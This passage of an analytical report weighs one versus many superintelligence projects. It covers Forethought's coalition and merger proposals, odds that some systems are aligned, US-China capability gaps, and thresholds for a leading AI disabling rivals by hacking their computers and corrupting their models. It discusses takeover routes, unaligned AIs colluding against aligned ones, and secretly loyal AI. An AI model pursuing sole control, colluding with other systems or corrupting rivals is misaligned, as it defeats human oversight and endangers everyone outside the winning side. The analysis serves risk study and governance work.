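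Forethought nevertheless prefers a coalition, because its members could resist if one of their governments became authoritarian. The members would check each other, but everyone outside the coalition would lose the ability to check the project by threatening it. Forethought's proposed weighted votes would give the United States a slight majority, so the internal check would also be weak for most decisions.

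Forethought argues that avoiding a dictatorship matters much more than including every country. Going from one person in charge to 100 million people with a say is eight tenfold increases, whereas going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion is only about one. But if each tenfold increase counts equally, replacing one ruler with a committee of ten matters as much as extending the vote from 800 million people to 8 billion, and the people who would be left out seem to have little reason to accept that.

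Forethought also recommends that outsiders get large benefits and credible reassurance that the project will not violate their sovereignty later. Otherwise they might steal the model, cut corners in building their own, or attack. The reassurance would be hard to make credible because of the commitment problem that Fearon describes. An agreement to reopen the arrangement after a few years, like the one the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat made, has the same weakness if the project has become unstoppable by then.

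### One Western project or several

The closest published comparison between one system and several covers only Western projects. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares merging the leading AI projects of the United States and its allies with keeping them separate, looking at the effects on racing, concentration of power and security.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because regulation could also restrain them and competition sometimes improves safety. Rival companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Pooling Western computing power might give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and American politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China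 would find it awkward to slow down.

It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure than several. It would have fewer systems to defend and probably more government help, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. A big enough project might also have so many staff and buildings that it gave thieves more ways in than several smaller projects would.

Forethought sees the clearest difference between one project and several in how much power they concentrate. A single project would have no competitors with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It would work more closely with the US government and face less pressure to sell its best systems to the public. Its staff could also more easily build an AI that was secretly loyal to someone. Market rules and formal checks could help, but the project would follow them as a matter of policy, whereas competing projects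 have to sell good products to survive.

Forethought's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that a merger would be good. Its best guess is that a merger would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. That guess depends partly on the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, which Forethought puts below 10 per cent, lower than many others do. Suppose a merger reduced that chance by a fifth but made a permanent dictatorship 3 percentage points more likely. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 10 per cent, the merger lowers it by 2 points, less than the 3 points it adds to the chance of dictatorship. If it starts at 40 per cent, the merger lowers it by 8 points and is clearly worthwhile.

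A single global project that included China would not be racing against it, which removes one of Forethought's main objections to merging. But the objection about concentrated power becomes stronger, because no foreign project would be left to expose abuses or sell an alternative.

Forethought thinks the design of a project matters more than the number of projects. One of its suggestions is a central project that would do only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests. The project would then have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The same arrangement could work between countries, with a global body building the base model and each country running its own advisor. The global body would still need a reason to keep sharing its models once it no longer had to.

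### If one system in ten is aligned

The arguments so far mostly assume that people can align AI with somebody's wishes. If alignment often fails, there is a different case for having many systems. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with humanity. A world with only one would have a 10 per cent chance of getting an aligned system, while a world with a hundred would have about ten. Those ten could speak up for people, trade on their behalf or join alliances that protect them, as small states do.

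With fewer systems, there might be no aligned one at all. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

where n is the number of systems whose alignment succeeds or fails independently. For ten systems this gives 65 per cent. If those ten were adaptations of three base models that passed on their alignment or lack of it, n would be 3 and the chance only 27 per cent.

People also need the aligned systems to be able to protect them. If s is the chance that they can, ten independent systems are better than one when

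0.65 × s > 0.10

so s has to exceed about 15 per cent. With three base models it has to exceed 37 per cent. And if rivalry led developers to cut corners, so that each of ten independent systems had only a 5 per cent chance of being aligned, the threshold would be 25 per cent. These are not demanding figures, but nobody has a good way of estimating s.

One threat to the aligned systems is slower growth. An aligned system spends some of its income on people, while a rival that doesn't care about people can reinvest everything. Suppose the aligned systems start with 10 per cent of the world's resources and grow by 9 per cent a year, while the rest grow by 10. After 50 years, the aligned share falls to 6.6 per cent, which may still be enough to bargain with. But if AI makes growth much faster, say 40 per cent a year for the aligned systems and 50 for the rest, the aligned share falls to about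 0.4 per cent over the same period.

Aligned systems could avoid most of this loss by investing as hard as their rivals now and spending more on people later. In an economy many times larger than today's, feeding and housing everyone might take only a tiny part of their income. This strategy fails if even small differences in spending put a system at a competitive disadvantage, or if years of dealing with ruthless rivals gradually change the aligned systems' goals.

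The other threat is that the unaligned systems combine. They would not necessarily be allies, since a system that fails to serve people could be pursuing almost anything, but they might all want the resources that people hold. Suppose ten systems each control 10 per cent of the world's resources, one is aligned, and the other nine agree to destroy it and share what it had. Each gains about 1.1 percentage points, so the attack is not worthwhile if each loses more than that in the fighting. Afterwards, any eight of the attackers could do the same to the ninth, so a system that foresees this has a selfish reason to defend the first victim.

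This protection disappears if AI systems can make promises they cannot break, because the nine could then agree to stop after one victim. It is also weaker if similar training methods gave all nine the same wrong aim, because they would then hardly be rivals. Researchers have found that current models share mistakes, which makes this a serious possibility, though those studies measured wrong answers rather than goals.

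Even a balance between hostile systems might be bad for people. Two superintelligences that fought for decades without either winning could destroy farms and cities that neither cared about. If such wars were likely, gambling on a single system could be safer. If they were rare, the case for many systems would be fairly good if each had a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, but it would weaken as that chance rose. At 95 per cent, a single system is already a good bet, and the main worry is who controls it.

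More developers would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build such systems at all. The argument for many systems over one applies only if at least one is built, so it does not show that adding developers today would make people safer.

### Whether the leader could shut out its rivals

All of this assumes that a world with several systems would keep several. A leading system that wanted to rule alone would have to disable its rivals before they could protect themselves, perhaps by breaking into their computers and corrupting their models. Let A be the time the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack, D the time a follower needs to build a defence, and L the follower's lag behind the leader. The attack succeeds if

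A < D + L

If an attack takes ten months and a defence takes two, a follower 6.5 months behind has its defence ready after 8.5 months and survives, but a follower 13.5 months behind needs 15.5 months and is defeated. If the attack takes one month and the defence still takes two, the leader wins even against a rival that started on the same day. Work on computer security suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Defenders may do better once they can invest enough to find and repair nearly every flaw.

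A leader that could win might still hold back from attacking, because it may not be sure that it is the leader, and a failed attack could lead to retaliation or the loss of trade. More rivals make an attack less attractive, because ruling alone means defeating all of them. If a leader had a 90 per cent chance of defeating each of nine rivals, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of defeating all nine would be about 39 per cent.

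The lead could also grow by itself. If every system doubles its capability at the same steady rate, the leader's advantage depends on how many doublings fit into the lag:

| Capability doubles every | Follower 1 month behind | Follower 6.5 months behind | Follower 13.5 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 3.1 times | 10 times |
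| 1 month | 2 times | 91 times | about 11,600 times |

The table is only a rough guide, since nobody has a single measure of capability that would make "91 times" meaningful. But it shows that a lead of a few months is modest when progress is slow and could be overwhelming when it is fast. A doubling every month seems unlikely for now. Training a large new model can take three to six months, extra training brings diminishing returns, and it needs more chips and power stations, which people can build only so fast. These limits would matter less if a system could learn new skills without being retrained, or if its developers could improve the software around it much faster than the model itself.

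### How far apart the leaders are

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also puts China's lag at six to seven months.

Other measures give a different impression:

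- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-owned newspaper, describes a performance gap of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record.
- El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which seven American and Chinese models built a website for a fictional coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly. China's Kimi K3 did the job for $11.91, compared with $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5.
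- Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an index of many tests on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. It warns that the lag could grow to nine months.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Making a coffee website is too easy a task to separate the best models, and models 3 per cent apart on one set of tests can be many months apart on another. The index recently changed its methods in a way that slightly hurt the Chinese models. Hard tasks, such as finding flaws in a rival's software, matter most for a decisive advantage, and Tom's Hardware singles out cybersecurity as an area where Chinese models fall short. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown China behind over the past year, even while people kept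 describing it as catching up.

The gap is small partly because Chinese developers can follow the leaders closely. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already proved, and rent or smuggle American chips. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. In the example with a ten-month attack, a lead that long would turn a failed attempt at sole rule into a successful one. A government that wanted to rule alone would presumably first stop publishing and selling its best models, so today's gap may understate the lead it could build in secret.

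The leading American company's nearest rivals are other American companies. On the index that Tom's Hardware cites, OpenAI, Google and Meta all rank between Anthropic and the best Chinese model. This close competition makes it hard for one company to get far ahead, but it does less to stop one country from doing so. If the US government took over or merged the country's AI companies, several close rivals could become one project with a half-year lead over China.

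### Scale, mergers and coalitions

Rivals could also disappear without an attack. If the cost of training keeps rising, fewer developers will afford it. Forethought argued in a 2024 analysis that this leads to fewer projects but not necessarily to one. Suppose training a leading model costs $10 billion and the market is worth $25 billion. Two developers that split the market each take $12.5 billion and make a profit. If the cost rises to $15 billion and the market does not grow, only one can make a profit. But governments may prevent monopolies, and competition might produce enough new ideas to justify the extra cost.

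Human organisations become harder to manage as they grow, because managers pursue their own careers and information gets lost between departments. A large AI system might avoid much of this, since its copies could share the same goals and exchange information far faster than people can talk. Bigger systems might then keep their advantage at sizes where a human company or empire would start to fall apart. If one country handed its whole economy to a single AI ruler and grew much faster, others might feel they had to copy it. Many people in the West wanted to imitate the Soviet planned economy when it seemed to be doing well.

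But a country whose economy grows slowly can keep its own system as long as its people are satisfied and richer countries don't conquer it, although it will have less and less influence over the rest of the world. Rival AI systems might also agree to merge, to save the resources they use to guard against each other. If the systems are national advisors, their governments would have to consent to the merger.

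Coalitions are the main force against concentration. Suppose the strongest of eight systems has 30 per cent of the world's power and the others have 10 per cent each. It could defeat any one of them, but four together would outweigh it. European states repeatedly formed such coalitions against whichever of them was becoming too strong. The weaker systems would have to act in time, though. If the leader doubled its power each year and the others grew by half, it would be stronger than all seven combined within three years. Each of the seven would also prefer to let the others fight, and the leader could offer some of them a share of the gains.

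Governments could slow the leader down earlier and more easily. Forethought suggests outside oversight, cheap public access to models close to the best, and requiring developers to sell competitors any model trained with a tenth of the computing power of their best one. It thinks such rules could make a decisive advantage very unlikely if governments implemented them well. They would work best between companies under one government, but no authority exists to impose them on both the United States and China.

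Better defences also have a drawback, because defences that stop a misaligned system from taking over also stop an aligned one from removing its misaligned rivals. A world that is good at preventing takeovers would have to live with several powerful systems for a long time, including some that nobody would have chosen.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post, offers one person's rough guesses at how likely these possibilities are. It gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project will aim for sole control and a one-third chance that it will aim for a balance between nations. It assumes that an attempt at sole control has a one-quarter chance of avoiding catastrophe, and an attempt at balance a three-quarters chance. These estimates imply about a 17 per cent chance of a single ruling nation, 25 per cent of a lasting balance and 58 per cent of catastrophe. A lasting balance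 comes out as more likely than a single ruling nation only because an attempt at balance is assumed to be three times as likely to avoid catastrophe, which outweighs its being half as likely to be tried.

The post counts it as a multipolar outcome if the nuclear powers build one superintelligence together under mutual inspection. There would be only one AI system, but no nation could dominate the others. This arrangement could preserve some outside correction, much as MSADS would with its many off-switches, if the participating states could still shut the system down and manage without it.
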